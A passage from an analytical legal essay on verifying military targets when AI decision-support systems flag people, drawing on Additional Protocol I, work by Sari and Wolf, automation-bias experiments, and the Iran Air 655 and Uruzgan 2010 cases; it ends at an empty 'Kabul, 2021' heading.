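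A woman filming soldiers from a window may be sending their position to a mortar crew, which would be direct participation in hostilities. She may instead be a journalist, or want to show her family what is happening in the street. If she is making propaganda, she is supporting the war only indirectly and keeps her protection from attack. Her face and posture could be the same in all these cases. An intercepted message might show who is receiving the pictures and what they are for.

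A fighter who raises his hands while still holding a rifle is perhaps the most dangerous case for both sides. Article 41 does not make dropping the weapon a condition of surrender, so he may already be protected. A weapon detector would correctly find the rifle, which might raise his threat score. If the soldiers have cover and a few seconds, they can shout at him to put the rifle down. His response would give them new evidence about his intention, which they could not get from further analysis of the same frame.

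### The camp-protection scenario

In a scenario from the paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, an officer can wait for such evidence. An airborne sensor monitors several square kilometres around a camp with two security perimeters. The software reports a fast vehicle to the south and a group approaching from the east. It classifies the group as people with high confidence, but its classification of their activity is uncertain. "Playing" and "running" have similar scores, and "digging" has a lower score but is still possible.

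The screen shows a threat analysis and how much each feature, such as speed, direction or the number of objects, contributed to it. It also shows that the people are too far away and that more information is needed. The officer points two cameras at the scenes. One shows that the group are children playing, and the software recommends asking the local police to escort them away. The other shows armed people on a truck that has turned towards the camp, so the threat level rises and the software recommends stronger measures. The officer may act before the software makes a recommendation, reject a recommendation or wait.

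This is an illustrative design, and the paper reports no trial with real officers. The officer could tell that the group were children because of the closer camera view, not the explanation of the score. A bar chart can show that speed raised the score, but not why anyone was running. The truck is also less clear-cut than the scenario suggests, since armed men driving towards a camp could be local police.

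An explanation can help more in identifying an object. For a submarine scenario in the same paper, the researchers ran a classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier's top labels were training ship, at 28%, and military patrol boat, at 20%. A heat map showed that the harpoon on the bow had raised the military score, and a person who recognised the harpoon could correct the mistake.

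### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter about to attack. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recorded data.

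The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. American rules of engagement allowed commanders to respond to hostile intent without waiting for an attack. An Iraqi attack had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the Fourth of July. Seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missile launch, and Captain Rogers knew of a possible threat for only about the last four.

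The airliner's transponder, a device that answers radar signals with a code, sent a civilian code throughout the flight. The first serious error came when a crewman briefly saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s and linked it to the airliner. He had left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew then labelled the contact "F-14" on the large screen.

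Later, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, while his console showed it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed this on without checking his own console. The large screens could not display altitude. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only as it fell after the missiles hit. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had confused range with altitude. In either case, the error was the reverse of automation bias, because the crew trusted one another's reports over the machine's correct data.

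Rogers listed 16 reasons for judging the aircraft hostile, and correct data would have removed only some of them. The reports of a military code and a descent were false. Warnings about Iranian plans made an attack more likely in general but did not concern this aircraft specifically. The aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes, but the ship was about a mile from the centre line of the airliner's route. It had not answered the radio, but several warnings went out on a military frequency to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

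The aircraft was also emitting no radar signals that the ship could detect. Rogers noted that an F-14 could fly with its radar off, so the lack of signals did not reassure him. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless partly because it was emitting no radar signals. He was assessing the danger to his own ship, some 18 miles away, but two of his crew had also identified the contact as a pilgrim flight. On the Vincennes, an officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement.

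Rogers had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the electronic evidence did not fit, and he fired at about ten. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Senior officers disagreed about the importance of the false reports that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive.

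The first official account repeated the crew's errors. Crowe initially said the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. The crew had said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American association for diplomatic history, places it in Iranian territorial waters. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to change the cruisers' displays and give their operators psychological tests, but not to discipline anyone.

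Fogarty also drafted a notice to Iran stating that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". Under his proposal, American ships would have presumed aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet, with separate arrangements for helicopters and small planes. This would have replaced a judgement about the pilot's intentions with a height that both sides could measure. Crist rejected the recommendation, saying that the international civil aviation body was already handling the matter.

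## How certain an attacker must be

Soldiers watching a man near a checkpoint through cameras and software will rarely be certain who he is or what he is doing. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires them to do everything feasible to verify that he is a lawful target. Article 50(1) adds that they must treat him as a civilian in case of doubt.

An attacker can comply with one of these rules and break the other. Suppose the soldiers think the man is 95% likely to be a fighter, and a sentry with binoculars could find out in ten seconds without risk. If they fire without asking the sentry, they have not done everything feasible to verify the target, even if the man turns out to be a fighter. Suppose instead that they have made every feasible check and still put the probability at 30%. They have met the duty to verify, but they may not attack him, because the doubt is too great.

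### The four elements of verification

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides target verification into four elements. Attackers must gather information about the possible target, assess how reliable the information is, decide how the law applies to the facts, and confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the one they assessed. Sari calls the last element individuation. The article is about autonomous weapons, but the duty to verify targets is the same when software only advises.

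At the checkpoint, the label "rifle, 0.9" describes the object in the man's hands. It does not show how often the detector mistakes pipes for rifles at dusk, whether the man is a fighter or a clinic guard, or whether the man now 200 metres down the road is the one in the clip or someone else in a similar jacket.

Sari argues that the duty attaches to the actual person or object, not to a category. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty supports this reading by requiring attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and so does the case law of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not accept a mere assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They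 looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeals judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful.

"Everyone who scores above 80" is also a category. Even if nine in ten people in it are fighters, the attacker still has to verify that the person he is about to attack is a fighter. The group's record is evidence about that person, but it does not replace the checks that somebody could feasibly make on him.

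The duty also continues until the attack. Under NATO's procedure for planned strikes, staff compile a folder on the target, test the intelligence in it and assess whether an attack would be lawful. A commander then approves the target. These steps may happen weeks before the attack, and they rely on the folder's description of the target. Positive identification, just before the attack, links that description to a real person or object. NATO doctrine requires reasonable certainty at this stage that the specific person or object is a valid military objective.

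The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. Norway's manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. A name on an approved list, or a score that a program calculated last week, is therefore not enough to verify a target.

Sari cites a warning by the targeting researcher Merel Ekelhof that a single intelligence source may sometimes satisfy the formal procedure for positive identification without showing that the target is lawful.

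The Protocol's drafters rejected a version requiring attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective, because it seemed to demand the impossible. The duty concerns the attacker's conduct rather than the result, so the death of a misidentified civilian or of a fighter does not by itself show whether the attacker met it. Switzerland and Austria thought at the time that only senior commanders could carry out such duties. The British manual now extends them to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have some discretion over the attack.

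### Where a civilian can end up on the list

Most writing on precautions with decision-support systems concerns the operator, who may be short of time or trust the machine too much. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, looks beyond the operator and divides the process into stages at which a force could prevent an error.

| Stage | What the force decides | How a civilian could become a target | A possible precaution |
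|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which people or classes of people it may attack | The force treats an armed group's cooks as fighters | Legal review of the class |
| Choice of method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will pick out members of the class | The chosen method makes more errors than another that was available | Comparing the methods' errors |
| Choice of features | Which signs count, and how many a person must show | Many civilians show the same signs | Measuring the errors and requiring a closer match |
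| Classification | Whether this person shows the signs | The software malfunctions, or an operator approves a wrong result | Correcting the software; giving operators more time |
| Identification and location | Whether the person at this place is the one on the list | A fighter has lent his phone to his brother | Confirming by sight or from a second source |

Soldiers in conventional fighting usually need either to classify a person or to identify him. They can classify a man in enemy uniform without knowing his name, and if they are looking for a particular commander, somebody has already settled his status. When software compiles lists from data, both steps are necessary, because the software classifies a person who is somewhere else and the force then has to find and identify him. As with a watchlist, an error in either step can lead the force to the wrong person.

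Wolf argues that the duty to take feasible precautions covers every stage of targeting. Legal commentary has mostly discussed the first stage, which is deciding whether an object, such as a certain bridge, is a military objective. But that decision would achieve little if the force could then be careless about which bridge it hit. In Wolf's example, lawyers correctly find that a factory is a military objective, but the pilots fly too high to distinguish it from similar-looking civilian factories. NATO misidentified a target in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade believing it was a different building.

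The argument explains the rule's purpose convincingly, but it is less clear who must take the precautions. The Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who chooses features in peacetime may not be planning one. The commander who later uses the system certainly is, so he or his staff must at least find out which features it relies on and how well they work.

### Features and the closeness of the match

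Wolf distinguishes two kinds of feature. One is the legally determinative feature, which is the fact that makes someone a lawful target. For example, if a force has concluded that certain people are lawful targets because they are transporting munitions for an armed group, a system that detects them doing so uses a determinative feature. The system can still be wrong about what they are carrying, for example by mistaking a crate of vegetables for a crate of shells.

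Proxy features only correlate with such facts. Even a uniform is a proxy, since a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, not because of his clothes. Where armies reliably wear uniforms and civilians do not, uniforms are such a good proxy that attackers can practically ignore the remaining error. Fighters who mix with civilians avoid such a clear sign, so a system has to combine many weak signs into what Wolf calls a composite proxy feature.

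In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten of a system's proxy features has a 90% probability of being a target. With nine of the ten, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing. A further feature can also lower the probability. In the example, learning that the person is a woman reduces it from 90% to 0.1%.

According to press reports that Wolf cites, the features Israel used to identify targets included membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. War can make such signs less reliable. Once shelling has driven most families from their homes, many civilians will have changed address several times, so a pre-war accuracy figure no longer applies.

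The force must also decide how close a match it requires. Wolf supposes that people who show the complete set of features are targets 99% of the time, but that only half of all targets show the complete set. A force that insists on a full match will wrongly flag few civilians but miss half the targets. If it accepts a match on 90% of the features, it will find more targets but wrongly flag more civilians.

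Wolf gives no figures for the looser match. The table below assumes 1,000 fighters in the area and uses invented results for two looser settings.

| Match required | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right | Right among those added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 500 | 5 | 99% | – |
| Looser | 800 | 89 | 90% | 78% |
| Loosest | 900 | 300 | 75% | 32% |

The last column matters because the duty applies to each person flagged. Moving to the loosest setting added 100 fighters and 211 civilians, so most of the people added were civilians, even though three-quarters of all the flags at that setting are right. A commander who sees only the average, or only a name without its score, cannot tell that a person near the bottom of the list is probably not a fighter.

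Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in two senses. When discussing the choice of method, Wolf defines it as the share of non-targets whom the system wrongly flags, which is the false positive rate as defined earlier. In the 99% example, the "1 in 100" is the share of flags that are wrong. If 100,000 civilians live in the area, the loosest setting has a false positive rate of only 0.3%, although one flag in four is wrong. With only 100 fighters among the same civilians, the lower base rate would reduce the share of full-match flags that are correct from 99% to 91%.

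### How much doubt may remain

Article 50(1) does not specify how much doubt requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian. If any doubt were enough, soldiers could hardly ever lawfully attack a person without a uniform, so most states and lawyers accept that an attack can be lawful despite some uncertainty. The standards that Sari collects show that they disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable.

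| Source | How much doubt it allows |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol (1987) | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| United Kingdom | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| Norway | The person or object must be more likely than not a lawful target |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United States | An honest and genuine belief that rests on more than speculation |
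| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | Doubt rules out an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker hold back |

The ICRC commentary's standard requires attackers to look again rather than give up the attack for good. Many lawyers reject it as unrealistic because intelligence in war is seldom complete. The standard is a modest demand when a drone can take a second look in a few seconds, but it is unrealistic for a soldier under fire.

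The reasonable-attacker test requires the attacker's belief to be reasonable as well as sincere. In the *Karadžić* case, the appeals judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, in the circumstances and on the information available, that the object was making an effective contribution to military action. Much then depends on which information counts as available. The investigation into Iran Air Flight 655 found that Captain Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him, but a console on the same ship showed the airliner's true altitude.

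The US manual's 2023 revision relies more on the commander's honesty. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in an American law journal, describes the new text. The manual sets no standard of proof for overcoming its presumption that people and objects are protected. Commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they judge the available information in good faith and take feasible precautions. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Speculation is not enough, and the manual gives the example of treating a man as a target merely because he is of military age.

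Good faith alone gives little protection against a misleading display, because a commander who does not know what a threat score of 0.8 means can still sincerely believe that the man it refers to is a fighter. The manual's list of feasible precautions is more useful because it begins with reviewing how accurate and reliable the supporting information is. The manual also describes the relevant information as information that bears on whether the target meets the legal standard. A score that measures only how dangerous someone seems fits that description poorly.

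The word "presume" is in dispute. In a Lieber Institute post, Nasu and Watts point out that the Protocol's drafters deliberately wrote that a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered" a civilian, partly so that ordinary soldiers would understand the rule. They argue that because the American text applies whether or not there is doubt, it seems to require soldiers to start by regarding everything around them as civilian. They fear that this will make troops hesitate.

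Cox, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls the presumption of civilian status superfluous because anyone with no sign of combatant status is a civilian by definition. He also objects that the manual does not say how much evidence is needed to overcome the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, also expected confusion over how to apply the new text.

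A presumption of civilian status matters when information is missing. If the microphone and camera fail, soldiers who presume that a man is a civilian know not to attack him. A program that calculates a score from the remaining inputs has no such default unless its developers built one in.

Governments can also demand more certainty than the law requires. In 2013 the Obama administration adopted policy standards for counter-terrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. The standards required near certainty both that the intended target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. A president can relax such a policy without a change in the law.

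Forces also vary their procedures with the urgency of the situation. According to The Hill, US Africa Command has military lawyers decide before a deliberate strike whether its intended targets are lawful combatants. It has a different approval process for defensive strikes, which it carries out when American or partner forces are in imminent danger.

### Whether the standard should be a number

A numerical threshold would be easier to apply consistently than a phrase. Two officers who read the same manual may take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and 95% without realising that they disagree. Investigators could also check afterwards whether a unit had kept to a number. Any system that shows only names above a certain score already applies a numerical threshold. If commanders do not set it, an engineer or a unit that needs more targets may do so.

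Norway's standard, "more likely than not", means a probability of more than 50%. On its own, that would be a low bar. If a force attacked 100 people who were each 51% likely to be lawful targets, it should expect about 49 of them to be protected. But Nasu and Watts report that the Norwegian manual also calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking.

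Sari considers the search for a fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk that misidentification poses. Decision theory offers a simple model of this view. Let p be the probability that the man is a lawful target, B the benefit of attacking him if he is, and H the harm of attacking him if he is not. Attacking has a positive expected value only if

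p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, p must be above 90%. If the man may be about to fire a rocket at a crowded barracks, the benefit might be three times as large, and the required probability would fall to 75%. The same evidence could therefore justify an attack in an emergency but not when the soldiers can wait.

The model also shows a weakness in a purely sliding standard. If the benefit were nine times the harm, the model would justify attacking a man who was only 10% likely to be a fighter, and Article 50(1) would protect nobody whenever the benefit was large enough relative to the harm. A flexible standard therefore needs a minimum level of certainty that applies however great the advantage. "More likely than not" could serve as that minimum, with a higher requirement whenever there is time to learn more.

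Any numerical threshold is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to calculate p. A score of 0.9 means 90% only if the system is calibrated for that day's cameras, district and base rate, and few forces could establish this during a war. A rule requiring 90% could therefore be weaker than it looks, because a unit could satisfy it using a system whose 0.9 scores were right only half the time.

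*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) objects to quantification more broadly, arguing that heavy reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgement that the law requires. It deals mainly with proportionality, and one of its examples is the American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The value was not meant to define what was lawful, but an officer who works with a limit of ten may start to regard nine deaths as acceptable and look less hard for ways to avoid them. A certainty threshold could similarly weaken verification if an operator who sees 91% beside a minimum of 90% stops looking for reasons to doubt that figure.

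Human judgement without numbers also goes wrong. The crew of the Vincennes had correct data but reported the opposite. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should produce more false positives than people, and people also make mistakes when they review its results. Without measurement, a force cannot know whether software or people perform worse, or whether an error was an exception.

The objection is therefore more convincing against basing the decision on a number alone than against measuring errors. An officer who knows that a detector is wrong in one case out of five at dusk must still judge the particular man on the road, taking into account what the sentry has just reported. Whether a machine may ever make the legal assessment itself is a separate dispute.

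### What counts as feasible

States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This makes the duty to take feasible precautions unusual, because a state may argue that a particular precaution would have been too burdensome. As Wolf notes, no state could defend a deliberate attack on a civilian object by making that argument about the prohibition on such attacks.

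Whether a precaution is feasible depends on factors such as the time, staff and computing power it requires, the danger to the attacker's own troops and the chance that the target escapes. Under New Zealand's manual, for example, commanders are to consider the reconnaissance available to them, how complete and reliable their information already is, and the risk of gathering more. In Wolf's view, a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages, though this comparison does not use the same scale as the proportionality rule.

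Wolf's example is a more complex set of features that would halve the errors but take longer to develop and run. If 20 flags in 100 are wrong, the change spares ten civilians in every 100 flags. If one in 100 is wrong, it spares one civilian in every 200 flags, which may not justify the extra time. But the comparison should consider the number of people as well as the error rate. For a system that flags 20,000 people, halving an error rate of one in 100 still removes 100 civilians from the list.

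The wording of the duty is also contested. The Protocol requires attackers to do "everything feasible", while the US manual refers to "feasible precautions" without the word "all". Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, criticised the US wording as a dangerous lowering of the standard. The difference could matter when a unit makes only one of several possible checks, such as consulting the no-strike list, using a second camera or shouting a warning.

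Better technology can raise the standard an attacker must meet, because the duty to verify targets requires the most effective means reasonably available. If a force has a drone overhead with a good camera, it cannot rely on the blurred clip from the gate. Sari cites the lawyer Kimberley Trapp's argument that states must also develop their ability to gather information, in proportion to their resources. An attacker does not have to use every new device. A face recognition program that produces many false matches in poor light would make verification worse, so leaving it off may be the better precaution.

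An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each proposed target can check 24 in an eight-hour shift, while one who spends a minute can check 480. Wolf counts the targets a force forgoes through slower checking as a military disadvantage of careful review. This reasoning creates a problem as software gets faster, because the more targets a program can propose, the more a force forgoes with each minute of checking, and the less checking the law would require.

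A long target list does not justify shorter checks on people who pose no immediate danger, because the duty applies to each attack and a force does not need to attack everybody on the list. If it can properly check only 24 of these people a day, it can attack at most 24 a day. Urgency is a better reason to shorten a check. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". When a rocket crew is about to fire, there may be only seconds to check.

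### When errors make a method indiscriminate

The burden of taking a precaution does not excuse an unlawful method of attack. Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a method that cannot be directed at one. Wolf argues that using a set of proxy features may amount to an indiscriminate attack if it produces an extremely high rate of false positives and the operators do not correct it. Neither Wolf nor the Protocol gives a figure for that rate.

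The errors that matter are those that remain after human review. Suppose 40 of every 100 people the software flags as fighters are civilians. If reviewers reject 30 of those civilians and none of the fighters, 14% of the people they approve as targets are civilians, compared with 40% if they approve every flag. The same software could therefore be part of a defensible method in one headquarters and an indiscriminate one in another.

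A single misidentification does not make a method indiscriminate, and an attacker who made every feasible check may have broken no rule. But a force that has learned that 40% of the people it attacks on a system's advice are civilians, and carries on as before, can no longer describe the next civilian death as an unforeseen mistake.

A force that has never measured its error rate cannot know whether it is in this position, and for Wolf, measuring that rate is the first precaution in choosing features. One way is to take a random sample of flags and have investigators thoroughly check each flagged person using other sources. If they find ten errors in 100 flags, the true share of wrong flags is probably between about 5% and 18%.

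## What a human reviewer catches and misses

Before anyone acts on a flag from a decision-support system, a person usually checks it. How well this check protects civilians depends largely on the reviewer's detection rate, which is the share of wrong flags the reviewer rejects. The share of correct flags the reviewer approves also matters, because a reviewer could reach a 100% detection rate by rejecting every flag.

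### What review does to the numbers

The system in the base-rate example flagged 475 targets and 1,990 other people. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong flags and approves 95% of the right ones. The reviewer spares 1,194 people who are not targets but wrongly approves 796 others, along with about 451 targets. About 36% of the approvals are right, compared with 19% of the flags before review. For nine approvals in ten to be right, the reviewer would have to reject about 97.5% of the wrong flags.

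The number of flags a reviewer rejects is weak evidence of the detection rate. The reviewer in the example approves about half of all flags, as would someone who tossed a coin for each one. But the coin tosses would leave about 238 correct flags and 995 wrong ones, so the share of correct flags would stay at 19%. If a force reports only how often its officers overrule the software, outsiders cannot tell whether the officers do better than chance.

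A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the share of correct approvals from 36% to 57% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. That is unlikely when both look at the same picture.

### What the reviewer compares the flag with

The quickest form of review is a plausibility check, in which the reviewer looks at the material on the screen and decides whether the label seems reasonable. This check misses errors that software has already introduced into the material. If image clean-up software has added the shape of a rifle magazine to a length of pipe, the reviewer sees a magazine too.

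Even a perfect reviewer cannot catch errors that are not visible in the frames. Suppose that 1,200 of the 1,990 wrong flags come from frames in which a pipe looks exactly like a rifle, and the other 790 come from obvious mistakes, such as a box drawn round a shadow. A reviewer who has only those frames can reject the 790, for a detection rate of 40%, but cannot reject any of the 1,200 without also rejecting real rifles that look the same.

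A reviewer can check the underlying evidence, such as the original footage, the minutes before the flagged frame, or the report that put a man's name on a watchlist. This can expose an ammunition magazine that the machine reported but the footage doesn't show, or a photograph filed under the wrong name. It is less likely to expose an informer's lie, and it cannot help if the original frame was ambiguous.

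An independent check uses evidence that the system did not, such as a sentry's view through binoculars or footage from a second camera at another angle. The new evidence must not be open to the same error as the old. A second intelligence report, for example, adds no support if it repeats the same informer's story as the first.

### Experiments with aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people follow advice when identifying military aircraft. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice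 was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so in the harder rounds, but the researchers varied the time limit and the hidden features together, so the result does not show how much of the difference was due to time pressure. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most.

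Changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgement. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and the whole aircraft visible, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public.

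The researchers measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, in the easier rounds, where participants could still work out the right answer from what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and AI background, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

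The 8% of cadets who switched understates how many would have let wrong advice through, because participants who had already misidentified the aircraft would have done so too. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 23% of the cadets' were wrong before they saw any advice. Adding the 8% brings the total to 31%, so the cadets' detection rate was roughly 69%, not 92%. The same calculation gives the public a rate of about 34%. On these rough figures, most of the cadets' advantage came from being better at recognising aircraft rather than from resisting bad advice.

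Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This is doubtful because they count anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. Their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the 524 or so easier rounds in which the cadets should have received AI advice of any kind. The 45% therefore seems to include many people who were right from the start.

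The researchers think West Point's training may explain why fewer cadets followed wrong advice, but they say they cannot prove it. The academy's selection of students or the three years between the two surveys could also explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the adjusted comparison this did not predict who would be misled. They were also more sceptical, and on balance disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

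### Confidence, order and explanations

The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether human or AI, as extensively tested than when they described it as still in training. The public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if testing indicates accuracy, but in this experiment it did not, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. Reviewers may likewise trust a threat score of 0.9 on a screen, whether or not anyone has checked how often such scores are right.

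Every participant in the experiments answered before seeing the advice. A military reviewer normally sees the software's label first, so he has no judgement of his own to compare with it. The experiments did not test that order, but it seems likely to make people more compliant. If it does, the measured rates understate compliance among most military reviewers. Software could hide its label until the reviewer has recorded what he sees.

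The experiments also left out errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. These errors matter in targeting because a weapon detector does not draw boxes around children, and a reviewer who checks only whether the boxed object is a rifle may never look at the rest of the picture.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best-designed explanations prompt users to question a result and verify it. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The heat map of the whaling ship gave the reviewer a harpoon to look for, but a bar chart of what raised a threat score gives the reviewer nothing similar to check.

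More accurate software can make reviewers less careful. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. These errors could cancel out an improvement in the software. If developers halved the 1,990 wrong flags to 995 but the reviewer caught only 20% of them instead of 60%, 796 wrong approvals would remain, the same number as before.

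### Uruzgan, 2010

Kahn and colleagues' participants were looking at a real aircraft, but people who watch surveillance video can also see weapons that do not exist, even without software to suggest them. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, fired on three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), which summarises an investigation by Major General Timothy McHale.

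A Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for three and a half hours. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same footage. The officer who had to decide on the strike was on the ground with a special forces team, several miles from the vehicles. He could not see them and relied on what the drone crew told him by radio.

The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed Los Angeles Times reconstruction, shows how early the suspicion hardened. At 5:08 a.m. an aircraft crew saw two drivers flash their headlights. Six minutes later the ground team replied that its commander intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them, but still needed a positive identification before he could order it. The drone pilot then thought he saw a rifle. The camera operator said it might be just a warm spot in the infrared picture.

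The screeners did notice children, reporting at least one near a vehicle at 5:36 and two soon afterwards. The camera operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot told the ground team about "a possible rifle and two possible children". Two hours later the camera operator said the children were more like adolescents or teenagers, and the ground team's radio operator answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The screeners had caught the most important fact in the footage, but the people who passed it on weakened it until it no longer counted against the strike.

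At 7:40 the ground commander declared a positive identification, citing weapons, the people's age and sex, and intercepted phone calls. No one had clearly identified a weapon. The calls, which came from a different source than the video, suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering somewhere in the area, but they were evidence about a particular car only if something connected them to it.

The crew also treated the lack of visible weapons as suspicious. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory based on McHale's file, recounts that the camera operator remarked on cold spots on the passengers' chests. The pilot replied that men had been wrapping things in their clothes to prevent identification. When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban, though devout Muslims ordinarily pray at that hour.

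A crew that treats both seeing a weapon and not seeing one as reasons to attack has stopped testing its belief that the people are fighters. This reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. If seeing a weapon makes it more likely that people are fighters, looking for one and not seeing it must make it less likely. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of being fighters, and the camera would show a weapon in half of all groups of fighters and a tenth of all groups of civilians. Seeing a weapon would raise the chance to about 56%, and failing to see one would lower it to about 12%.

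Higher headquarters was supposed to provide a further check. The officer on duty at the special forces operations centre in Kandahar had been in the post for three weeks and usually monitored eight to ten operations at once. The drone's video was on a giant screen in front of him, but he told McHale that he "just monitored and saw what happened". His seniors were asleep, and he did not think it necessary to wake them. No one at the centre consulted its military lawyers during the night.

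McHale found that the drone crew had ignored or downplayed information that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. By the time of the strike, the vehicles were no longer heading for the soldiers, which the drone crew explained as an attempt to outflank them. The helicopter crew stopped firing only when it saw brightly coloured clothing that indicated women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

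### Kabul, 2021

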